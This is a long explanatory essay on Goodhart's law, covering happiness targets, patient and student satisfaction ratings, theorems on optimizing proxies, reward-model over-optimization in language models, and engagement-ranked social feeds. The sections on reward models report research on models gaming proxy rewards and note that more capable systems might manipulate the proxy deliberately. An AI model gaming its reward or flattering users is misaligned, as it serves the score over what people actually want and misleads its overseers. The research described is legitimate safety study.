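In one model of government behavior, a government cares about citizens' happiness, its own private benefits and its party's ideology, and it needs enough votes to stay in power. It pursues its own mix of goals when re-election looks safe, but switches to pursuing votes when re-election is in doubt. Pursuing votes maximizes happiness only if voters reward the same things that make them happy. Voters may often do roughly that, since the political scientist George Ward found in 2020 that life satisfaction predicted governing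 parties' vote shares in Europe better than the usual economic indicators did.

A government that had to show rising happiness would also have a reason to manipulate the figure. Frey and Stutzer point to the rules for joining the euro, which limited budget deficits to 3% of GDP. Several countries, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to get under the limit. Happiness figures might be even easier to manipulate because there are many ways to measure happiness. If life satisfaction stagnated, a government could switch to another measure, such as how often people smiled the day before.

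Citizens might manipulate the figure too. *Political economy of happiness* (2022) argues that people's answers are trustworthy only while happiness is not an official goal. Once politicians' jobs depend on the average, opponents of the government have a reason to answer 2 when they mean 7. In a survey of 1,000 people, one such answer lowers the average by only 0.005 points, so the incentive is tiny, but respondents lose nothing by lying. If a tenth of them answered this way, the average would fall by half a point.

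A happiness target could fail even if everyone were honest. *Well Being Public Policy Needs More Theory* (2020) warns that the estimated effect of a factor such as education on well-being depends on many other conditions, and may change when they do. Suppose graduates are 0.3 points more satisfied than other people, partly because they get the better jobs. If everyone became a graduate, the number of those jobs would stay the same, so the gain would be smaller than 0.3 points.

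### What supporters reply

The British economist Richard Layard, the best-known supporter of happiness as a policy goal, argued in 2005 that principles like freedom often give little guidance on practical questions, such as how to treat criminals or reduce traffic. Governments have to weigh one benefit against another, and he thinks happiness is the right common measure. *A Happy Choice* (2019), which he wrote with Frijters, Clark and colleagues, again argues that well-being should be the goal of government. Prospect's *Against unhappiness*, a reply to the economist Paul Ormerod, compares ignoring happiness because it is hard to measure with looking for lost keys under a lamppost because the light is better there.

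Supporters of satisfaction targets can also point out that governments manipulate GDP, and Frey and Stutzer agree that their argument is no reason to maximize GDP instead. But researchers can check reported growth against satellite images, and they have no comparable check on reported satisfaction. They could compare an official survey with an independent one such as Gallup's, but people who wanted to punish the government could give false answers to both.

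Nobody has tested Frey and Stutzer's prediction properly at the national level, because no government has made much depend on its average satisfaction score. Hospitals and universities have tied money and careers to satisfaction scores for years, so they offer better evidence.

### Patient satisfaction and survival

Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, asks patients who have left hospital to rate, among other things, how well nurses and doctors communicated and how clean the hospital was. According to Hays (2016), these ratings made up 30% of the performance score Medicare used to adjust hospitals' payments in the 2014 financial year.

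Paying for high ratings makes sense only if patients give them for good care. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) casts doubt on whether they do. It used a national household survey in which nearly 52,000 adults rated their clinicians, and compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, adjusting for income, insurance, illness and earlier use of health care. In the following year, the most satisfied patients' care cost 8.8% more and their odds of hospital admission were 12% higher. Among the 36,000 people whose survival the researchers could track, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying over about four years (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

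Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which do harm. They cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain, though such scans rarely help. But very ill people may also depend more on their doctors and rate them more highly.

In *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the same survey. Satisfaction predicted only deaths that medical care could not have prevented. Only one of the five questions about care, whether clinicians spent enough time with the patient, was significantly related to mortality. Both results would make sense if doctors spend more time with dying patients.

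Fenton's team then repeated its study with almost 93,000 people in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). The team found no link between satisfaction and death when it adjusted only for social background. When it also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying within the two-year survey period. The link appeared only in women, which the researchers had not predicted.

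Allowing for health made the link stronger, which Jerant and colleagues see as evidence that the satisfied patients were not simply sicker. But the link could also grow stronger if cheerful people rate both their doctors and their own health generously. A cheerful woman who calls her health "very good" would then tend to be sicker than a gloomy woman who says the same, so comparing them would make satisfaction look dangerous even if it had no effect.

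A better test would send similar patients to different hospitals at random, and American ambulances come close to doing this. Where several ambulance companies serve one area, which one responds is largely random, and each company tends to favour certain hospitals. *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2019) used these differences between companies to compare Medicare emergency patients from the same postal code.

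The average hospital scored 67 out of 100 for patient experience. Going to a hospital that scored 10 points higher reduced the chance of dying within a year by 2.8 percentage points, from an average of 37.2%, and the chance of returning to hospital within 30 days by 2.1 points, from 15%. It had no clear effect on deaths within 30 days. When Doyle and colleagues also adjusted for other measures of hospital quality, the effect on one-year deaths shrank to 2.1 points and was only borderline significant, so part of the benefit probably came from other things that well-rated hospitals do well.

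For emergency hospital care, the ambulance study is much stronger evidence than the household surveys. It also agrees with *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, a 2014 review by Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues that linked better patient experience to safer hospitals and better clinical outcomes. But the ambulance data cover 2008 to 2012, and Medicare began to adjust payments based on these scores only in October 2012. The study therefore shows that patient ratings were a useful proxy before they became a payment target, but not whether they remained useful afterward.

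### Why Medicare dropped the pain questions

Medicare's survey asked patients how often staff controlled their pain well and did everything they could to help with it. As deaths from opioid painkillers rose, doctors complained that these questions pressured them to overprescribe. In 2016 the agency that runs Medicare removed the pain scores from its payment formula to eliminate any financial pressure doctors might feel, though it said there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions affected prescribing (CMS, 2016).

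Most of the research supported the agency's view of the evidence. AJMC's *HCAHPS pain scores not associated with opioid prescribing after surgery* describes a study that found no correlation between hospitals' pain scores and their opioid prescribing after surgery. KFF Health News' *Doctors Wrestle With Mixed Messages When Deciding Whether To Prescribe Painkillers* mentions another study that found a small link, which the researchers thought could have other causes.

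The sums at stake for a hospital were also small. In the 2014 financial year, Medicare held back 1.25% of hospitals' basic payments to fund the rewards. For a hospital that received $100 million in these payments, the survey's 30% share was $375,000. Pain was one of eight topics in the survey score, so it accounted for less than $50,000. An individual doctor could still feel real pressure because hospitals commonly base part of doctors' pay on patient ratings, as KFF Health News reports. A comparison between hospitals could easily miss an effect on the few doctors with the most pay at stake.

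In 2018 the survey switched to asking how well staff had talked with patients about their pain. Some critics thought even these questions could encourage prescribing, and Congress required their removal. The survey, known as HCAHPS, dropped its last three pain questions for patients discharged from October 2019 onward, according to its training slides (HCAHPS, 2019). Removing them was a reasonable precaution during an opioid epidemic, but the survey now has no direct questions about pain, so a hospital that neglects patients in pain has less to lose in its ratings.

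### Student ratings and later learning

Many universities consider students' ratings of teachers when deciding whom to promote. Researchers can check whether these ratings reflect learning by looking at how students do in later courses, where their earlier teacher no longer sets the work or the marks.

Scott Carrell and James West studied teacher ratings at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to teachers at random and gives every class in a course the same exams. They reported in 2010 that students of highly rated teachers tended to do better in the current course but worse in later, more advanced courses. Michela Braga, Marco Paccagnella and Mario Pellizzari used random assignment at Bocconi University in Milan and found in 2014 that the teachers who best prepared students for later courses got lower ratings. Ratings there also varied with the weather on the day students gave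 them.

Drilling students for the exam may give them an easier term and good marks, but making them work through proofs prepares them better for the next course. Students may also misjudge how much they are learning. In a 2019 experiment in Harvard physics classes, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues found that students learned more from working through problems themselves than from listening to a polished lecture, but felt they had learned less.

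A military academy and a selective Italian university are unusual places, so the negative relationship between ratings and learning may not hold elsewhere. In 2017 Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez combined studies that compared classes within the same course, and found no significant correlation between the two. Even if the correlation is zero rather than negative, schools have a good reason not to promote teachers for high ratings.

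Students may also have their own reasons to give high ratings. In 2008 a recording caught psychology staff at Kingston University in London urging students to answer the National Student Survey favourably. They warned that employers would think less of a degree from a department with poor results. England's university funding body excluded the department's results that year. Frey and Stutzer predicted this kind of strategic answering, but here staff encouraged it and the students stood to gain from a high score.

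### When people learn to want less

In her 2000 book *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. They then became much less content and began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

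"Adaptive preferences" is the philosophers' term for wants that shrink to fit what seems possible. They are why Sen objected to relying on very poor people's reported satisfaction. Better surveys would not solve this problem because, apart from any shift in how they used the rating scale, these women may really have been as content as they said.

A government that maximized satisfaction would have had a reason to cancel the programme. Layard could reply that the government should look further ahead, because clean water would eventually make the women healthier and more satisfied. That reply works if the water arrives, but if the government does not intend to supply it, keeping the women uninformed gives the higher score.

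Experts have often been wrong about what other people need, so it is unclear who may overrule a woman who says she is satisfied. But the women in Nussbaum's example changed their own minds once they knew more, so informing people need not mean overruling them. Adaptive preferences are unlikely to hide most deprivation, since people in poor countries rate their lives much lower on average than people in rich ones.

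Frey and Stutzer describe a related problem in the courts. If two people suffer the same injury in a car accident, a court that wanted to restore their satisfaction would award less to the one who adapts better. Maximizing satisfaction cannot determine whether this is fair, so they argue that citizens have to decide it through politics.

### Using the survey without rewarding the score

Satisfaction scores are least suited to rewarding individuals. Suppose patients rate doctors from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2 points. Chance can move a doctor's average by about 0.55 points up or down with 50 ratings, but a hospital's average by only 0.09 with 2,000. Most of the studies that Jerant and colleagues cite also found that scores depended more on the patients than on the doctor. A bonus for high scores would therefore mostly reward luck, and the rest could go to doctors who have trouble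 refusing patients' requests.

Jerant and colleagues recommend weaker rewards for high satisfaction scores, but they would still use the scores to find doctors with consistently low ratings and help them communicate better. A university could do the same with its teachers, and check how their students do in later courses before promoting anyone. Neither use gives people much reason to chase a slightly higher score, though a doctor who feared that being offered help would lead to dismissal might still do so.

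An independent statistical office should choose the sample, keep the questions and their order fixed, and publish how many people refused, so that it is harder for the organisation under review to influence who answers or how. The organisation should not contact respondents about their answers. Medicare already forbids hospitals to steer patients' responses, and it adjusts the scores for differences in patients' age, education and health.

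These rules would not reveal that people had learned to expect less. To detect that, a government needs to publish satisfaction scores alongside measures such as child malnutrition and access to clean water, and treat a high score in a badly deprived district as a reason to investigate.

Frey and Stutzer want governments to publish happiness figures, preferably several, down to the level of towns. Voters could then compare their town with others and question politicians about the difference. Mayors would still have some incentive to distort the figures, since they would like their town to rank first. But voters can consider other evidence and disagree about what it means, whereas a payment formula uses only the score.

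## Why harder optimization of a proxy can reduce what it stands for

Rewarding a score can backfire even if nobody tries to cheat. The more options someone compares, the more likely it is that the highest-scoring one scores well for the wrong reasons. Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely a process searches for ways to raise a score. A hospital manager might try five ways to cut waiting times, but an AI system can compare millions of options, so it can put far more pressure on a proxy than people usually do.

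### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimizing a proxy can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Suppose a government surveys 50 people in each of 1,000 towns and gives an award to the town with the highest average life satisfaction. The winner is probably contented, but its sample was probably also lucky, so its next score is likely to be lower. This is the regressional form, and it occurs with every imperfect proxy because choosing the highest score always selects partly for error.

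The extremal form appears when optimization pushes a proxy outside the range in which people observed its link to the goal. People who work 30 hours a week may be more satisfied than people who work 10, but a government that used hours worked as its proxy and pushed the average to 80 would probably make people miserable. The rule "more work is better" may have been slightly wrong all along, with an error too small to notice at ordinary hours, or something new, such as exhaustion, may happen at the extreme. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

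Children with many books at home tend to do better at school, partly because educated parents buy more books. If an education ministry posted 100 books to every family, the number of books at home would rise but the parents would be no better educated, so the number would predict children's school results less well. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the causal form. The problem would not arise if the ministry only used the number of books to predict which children needed help, without changing it.

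In the adversarial form, other people act on goals of their own, as officials in Xi'an did when they stuffed cotton yarn into air monitors. Such people can exploit any of the other forms, and several forms often occur together.

### Picking the best of many options

A simple calculation shows how much harm the regressional form does on its own. Suppose a government chooses among 1,000 projects using a score:

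proxy = value + error

Value and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is their sum, so it has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages 3.24, so the winning project scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Because value and error vary equally, value contributes half of that on average, or about 2.3.

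The government gets a project worth half its score, but that is still far better than the average project, which is worth 0. Comparing more projects would improve the result further.

This reassuring result depends on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size increases. Height has a light tail, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, but wealth has a heavy one, and some people are thousands of times as rich as average.

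Suppose one project in 1,000 also has a data glitch that adds anywhere from hundreds to millions of points to its score. If any project has a glitch, the one with the largest glitch wins. The table shows the winner's average value in three cases.

| Projects compared | No glitches | Glitches unrelated to value | Glitches only in projects worth less than −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
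| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 | −1.5 |

When glitches are unrelated to value, widening the search helps at first, but the gains later disappear. With 10,000 projects, the top score is almost certain to come from a glitch. Choosing that project is no different from choosing at random, because a glitch is as likely in a good project as in a bad one. Selection does worse than chance only if the largest errors occur mainly where value is low. This might happen in badly run projects, if the same carelessness ruined both the work and the data.

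### What the theorems add

Mathematicians have proved more general versions of both results. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average value returns to what it would be without selection as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, average value rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows the same rise and fall when value lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. It also shows that if value has the heavier tail, the highest scores mostly reflect value, so the proxy works very well.

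El-Mhamdi and Hoang then drop the assumption that error is independent of value and construct a case in which harder optimization of the proxy makes value fall without limit. Errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of value, so the proxy looks equally reliable everywhere. But the error's tail is thickest where value is lowest, so the most extreme scores come from the worst options.

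Dependence between value and error does not always cause this. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which value and error follow bell curves and can be correlated. As long as value varies more than error, value still rises without limit as optimization increases. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to go with low value, and optimization drives value towards its minimum. Value approaches that minimum faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the tail's thickness alone is not enough to predict how bad the damage will be.

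*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies these results to general-purpose AI. Developers cannot write down everything they want from such a system, so they cannot measure the error in their proxy or know what the tail of that error looks like. The paper concludes that nobody can predict the point at which further optimization becomes harmful, that harm is a plausible default under strong optimization, and that AI development needs a limit on optimization.

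The glitch example supports their point about the breaking point. Before the search begins, a project list with harmless errors looks the same as a list with a few disastrous errors. The claim that harm is the default is harder to accept, because the theorems cover only particular distributions, and not knowing whether a tail is heavy is no evidence that it is. Uncertainty can still justify limiting optimization if the possible harm is severe or irreversible, as they fear.

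### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also fail without random error, because it omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system that divides limited resources among several goods but whose proxy counts only some of them.

In a small version, a country has 100 units of resources. It uses a units for things that GDP counts and b units for something GDP omits, such as free time:

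value = √a + √b

The square roots mean that each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before. The country starts with a = b = 25, so half its resources are idle. An AI system then raises a as far as it can.

| a | b | Unused | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 10.0 |
| 75 | 25 | 0 | 13.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the system uses up the slack, and value rises to about 13.7. After that it can raise a only by cutting b. Each unit it moves from b to a adds less value than it removes, and the last one lowers value by almost a whole point. The proxy rises throughout, so someone watching only the proxy would see steady progress.

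Value in the country ends at its starting level only because the country began with so much slack. If it had started from a = b = 40, value would have begun at 12.6 and still ended at 10. An economy that already uses its resources well can therefore gain less from such a system and lose more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a much stronger result. A system that fully optimizes an incomplete proxy will reduce value below any given level, provided that at least one omitted good can fall far enough. In the example, b cannot go below zero, which limits the loss. Free time cannot go below zero either, but environmental damage could grow much worse before reaching a limit.

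The theorem assumes that people always want more of every good, that every good uses resources, and that the system keeps optimizing until the proxy reaches its maximum. It also assumes that extreme outcomes are either impossible with the available resources or undesirable, which diminishing returns can ensure. Under these conditions, the result holds whichever goods the designers include, as long as they leave at least one out. The assumption that the system keeps optimizing to the maximum is the easiest to question, since real governments and companies can change their targets.

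The paper's remedies relax the assumptions. If the system has to keep every omitted good at its starting level, the example stops at 13.7. But the designers then have to protect things they may not have thought of, which is close to the original problem.

People can also keep changing the proxy. At a = 75 and b = 25, an extra unit of b is worth more than an extra unit of a, so people would switch the target to b and stop when both reach 50, where value peaks at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such updates can guarantee improvement if people target the goods that currently matter most relative to the resources those goods use. The system must also avoid waste, change the world slowly enough for people to react, and let them change its target. Without the condition on waste, the safest course in the worst case is to switch the system off at once.

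### Experiments with reward models

Researchers have measured over-optimization directly in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This score is a proxy for what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested how optimizing against a proxy affects what the proxy stands for. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimized answers against the proxy, either by further training or by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while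 the proxy score kept climbing.

For picking the best of n answers, a simple curve described the gold score:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and it increases slowly with n. The initial gain depends on α, and β determines how quickly over-optimization removes it. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 150 answers, and falls back to zero at d = 4, which corresponds to the best of about 24 million.

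Gao and colleagues chose the curve after looking at values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This is much better evidence for the curve than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards. Larger proxy models and more training data both reduced over-optimization.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal form. Independent, bell-shaped error cannot explain the fall, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy. In the extremal form, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, for example, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping. The paper treats its own models as probably not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warns that the curves might break down for systems that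 could.

Developers commonly penalise a language model for moving too far from its starting point. In this experiment, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited the damage but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a penalty may not even limit the damage. A model can get an enormous average reward by very occasionally producing an answer whose reward is extremely inflated, while hardly differing from its original version and being no more useful.

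Kwa and colleagues also examined two openly available reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. Two models are a small sample, and in the paper's theorems, light tails protect value only if error is also independent of value. The fall Gao and colleagues observed suggests at least one of these conditions often fails.

### What newer experiments confirm and limit

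Later work has found the same pattern. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports over-optimization across training methods and model sizes. It also describes research by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slowed over-optimization, but with smaller gains each time. Gao and colleagues had predicted similar diminishing returns from their curve for further training. If the reward models get no worse from round to round, going from 1 round to 10 should help as much as going from 10 to 100.

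More data helps slowly too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly with

√(the smaller of K and ln M)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the optimization budget, the square of d in the earlier curve. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimization brings little benefit and risks harm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles ln M, from 6.9 to 13.8, and raises the achievable improvement by about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well. It gives developers a rule for increasing the budget as they collect data, although the theory behind it assumes that the quality of answers follows a bell curve.

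*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether an accurate proxy is safe to optimize. The researchers trained AI judges to choose the better of two short stories, with a larger AI judge as the reference. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before each verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often on a fixed set of stories, at every model size. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced better models in seven of eight matched comparisons.

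Training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. The writing model trained with the improved judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that the model trained with the original judge had at the same point. A developer would therefore have been right to prefer the more accurate judge only if they stopped training the writing model at its peak.

The comparison between kinds of judge is less clear because the researchers also trained the two kinds differently. The reference judge was itself verdict-only, so it may have shared quirks with the judges that did best. A smaller follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive. The experiment still shows that accuracy on a fixed test need not predict what happens under optimization.

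Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which combining reward models, or marking down uncertain scores, reduced over-optimization. For example, a developer can train five reward models and use the lowest of their scores, so that an answer has to score well on all five. This helps when the models make different mistakes. If all five learned from the same data to favor longer answers, the lowest score will favor them too.

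### Why an earlier correlation is not enough

A proxy would be safe to optimize without limit if it met four conditions, but few social indicators come close. It would count everything valuable that competes for the same resources. Improving the proxy would also improve the goal. Large errors would be rarer than large gains, and no more common among bad options than good ones. The people affected by the proxy would be unable to manipulate it.

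A strong correlation before optimization does not establish any of these conditions. If the government in the glitch example first tested its score on 100 projects, there would be a 90% chance that none had a glitch. In that case, the correlation between proxy and value would be about 0.71 in all three columns of the table, including the one where a search through 10,000 projects ends in disaster. Similarly, in the omitted-goods example, richer countries can have more of both a and b while there is slack, so the two may be positively correlated even though more a will require less b once the slack is gone.

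El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a simulated recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much its suggestions change users' tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. But the version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. In their power-law case, they estimate that safely selecting the top 1% of options would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

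Less selective methods can be much safer. Instead of taking the highest score, the government could choose at random among all projects that score at least 3. About 6% of these would be glitches, and the chosen project would be worth about 1.7 on average, or 1.6 if glitches occurred only in bad projects. Searching through 10,000 projects would no longer do any harm. But with a cut-off of 5, about 83% of the projects that qualified would be glitches, and the government would need some idea of how common glitches are to know where to set the cut-off.

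To find out whether optimizing a proxy still serves the goal, someone has to check the goal itself during optimization. A government could audit 50 of the projects that pass the cut-off and lower the cut-off if many turn out to be bad. For language models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with human judgments that were not used in training, and with prompts designed to make it fail. These checks stop being informative once developers optimize against them, for example by training 1,000 versions and releasing the one that does best on the human check.

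## AI systems trained on engagement and approval

Social media feeds and chatbots already optimize proxies for what people value. Feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent, and developers train chatbots partly on users' approval. Both signals are informative, since people often click on what interests them and approve of answers that help. But people also reply to posts that infuriate them and approve of answers that flatter them.

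### How a feed ranks posts

For each post it could show, a ranking system estimates how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. The estimates come from records of how people responded to earlier posts. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. With only two kinds of engagement, the formula is:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment)

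The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. Real systems use more predictions. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a tweet, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

The company chooses the weights, and they can reverse the order of posts, as two imaginary posts show.

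| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if both count 1 | Score if a comment counts 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| A political insult | 5% | 4% | 0.09 | 1.25 |

The photo ranks first when likes and comments have equal weight. If a comment counts 30 times as much as a like, the insult ranks first, even though 96% of users would not comment on it.

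### Facebook's attempt at a better proxy

In January 2018, Facebook tried to replace its proxy with one closer to well-being. Adam Mosseri, who ran its News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would prioritize posts that led to conversations and "meaningful interactions between people". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that interacting with people was better for well-being than passively watching videos. He said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

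The company also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation based on internal documents, found that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared users would eventually leave.

Facebook measured success in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends or strangers. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reports that since 2017 Facebook had given emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like.

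Facebook got some of the results it wanted. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly held up better in tests. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in a Facebook survey that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

A BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth as many points as 480,000 likes. Political parties noticed what worked and adapted their posts, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because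 of the change.

Facebook's own researchers reported that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts. They had less reason to blame the algorithm than publishers and political parties did. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party may prefer to blame Facebook for its own nastiness. A Facebook spokesman also pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

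They proposed removing a boost for posts that seemed likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Early tests on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the meaningful social interactions score. Facebook had introduced that score to serve well-being, but two years later, a change that might have served well-being better could be launched more widely only if it did not significantly lower the score.

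### What users say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether 806 Twitter users wanted what engagement ranking selected for them. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets from the engagement-ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order.

The tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also made users feel worse about their political opponents. Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Users rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but rated its political choices 0.18 lower. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the engagement-ranked feed kept people on the platform longer. Engagement was therefore a weak but usable guide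 to what people wanted in general, though it was misleading for political tweets.

A later study suggests that replies are much of the reason X's algorithm shows people posts that conflict with their values. Researchers surveyed 715 American X users about 19 values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the conflict showed up mainly in the posts people replied to. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on the feed.

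Facebook's points show how this can happen. If a user likes 93 posts she agrees with and angrily replies to 7 others, the replies account for 210 of her 303 points. A system that used those points to learn her interests would mostly learn what makes her angry. The study of X was observational, however, so it cannot establish how much of the mismatch replies caused.

Ranking by stated preferences can make a feed more one-sided. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets for each user, based on whether the user said they wanted to see more tweets like each one. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by putting the less hostile ones first, hostile content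 fell sharply without the feed becoming more one-sided. Each feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them already selected for engagement, so the results are weak evidence of what a full-scale version would do.

### Redesigned feeds

The best evidence that a different ranking rule can work comes from Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady around the 2024 US election. The experiment randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another put the newest first. The third ranked posts lower if they were likely to be toxic or came from people who posted constantly, and higher if they were likely to start a constructive exchange.

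Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the newest-first feed. It also made users see their network as more hostile to the other party, but did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. The redesigned feed reduced toxic content, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

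This makes it harder for companies to argue that people will dislike a calmer feed. But Bluesky's users lean left. Companies that sell advertisements also need people to spend time on the feed, not just enjoy it, so a large platform might still lose money by making its users happier.

X says it has fixed part of the problem. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in August 2026 that the system for predicting replies had been the largest source of ragebait, or posts designed to provoke anger. In July, X therefore gave predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times as much weight, and Bier said ragebait then fell roughly tenfold. This is X's own account, but the mechanism is plausible because people usually have friendlier reasons to reply to a friend than to a stranger.

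Users can also choose the weights themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) let people set how much their feed should reflect each of several values. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds matched people's values and looked very different from engagement-ranked ones. Letting users choose the weights could limit people to posts they already agree with, so it may suit some values better than others.

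Turning off a feed's algorithm may not reverse its effects on users. Science Media Centre's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 5,000 American users received either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on increased engagement and moved people's political opinions to the right, but turning it off did not move them back, possibly because people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced them to. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps, so feeds' influence on politics may vary between platforms.

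### What happens when people quit

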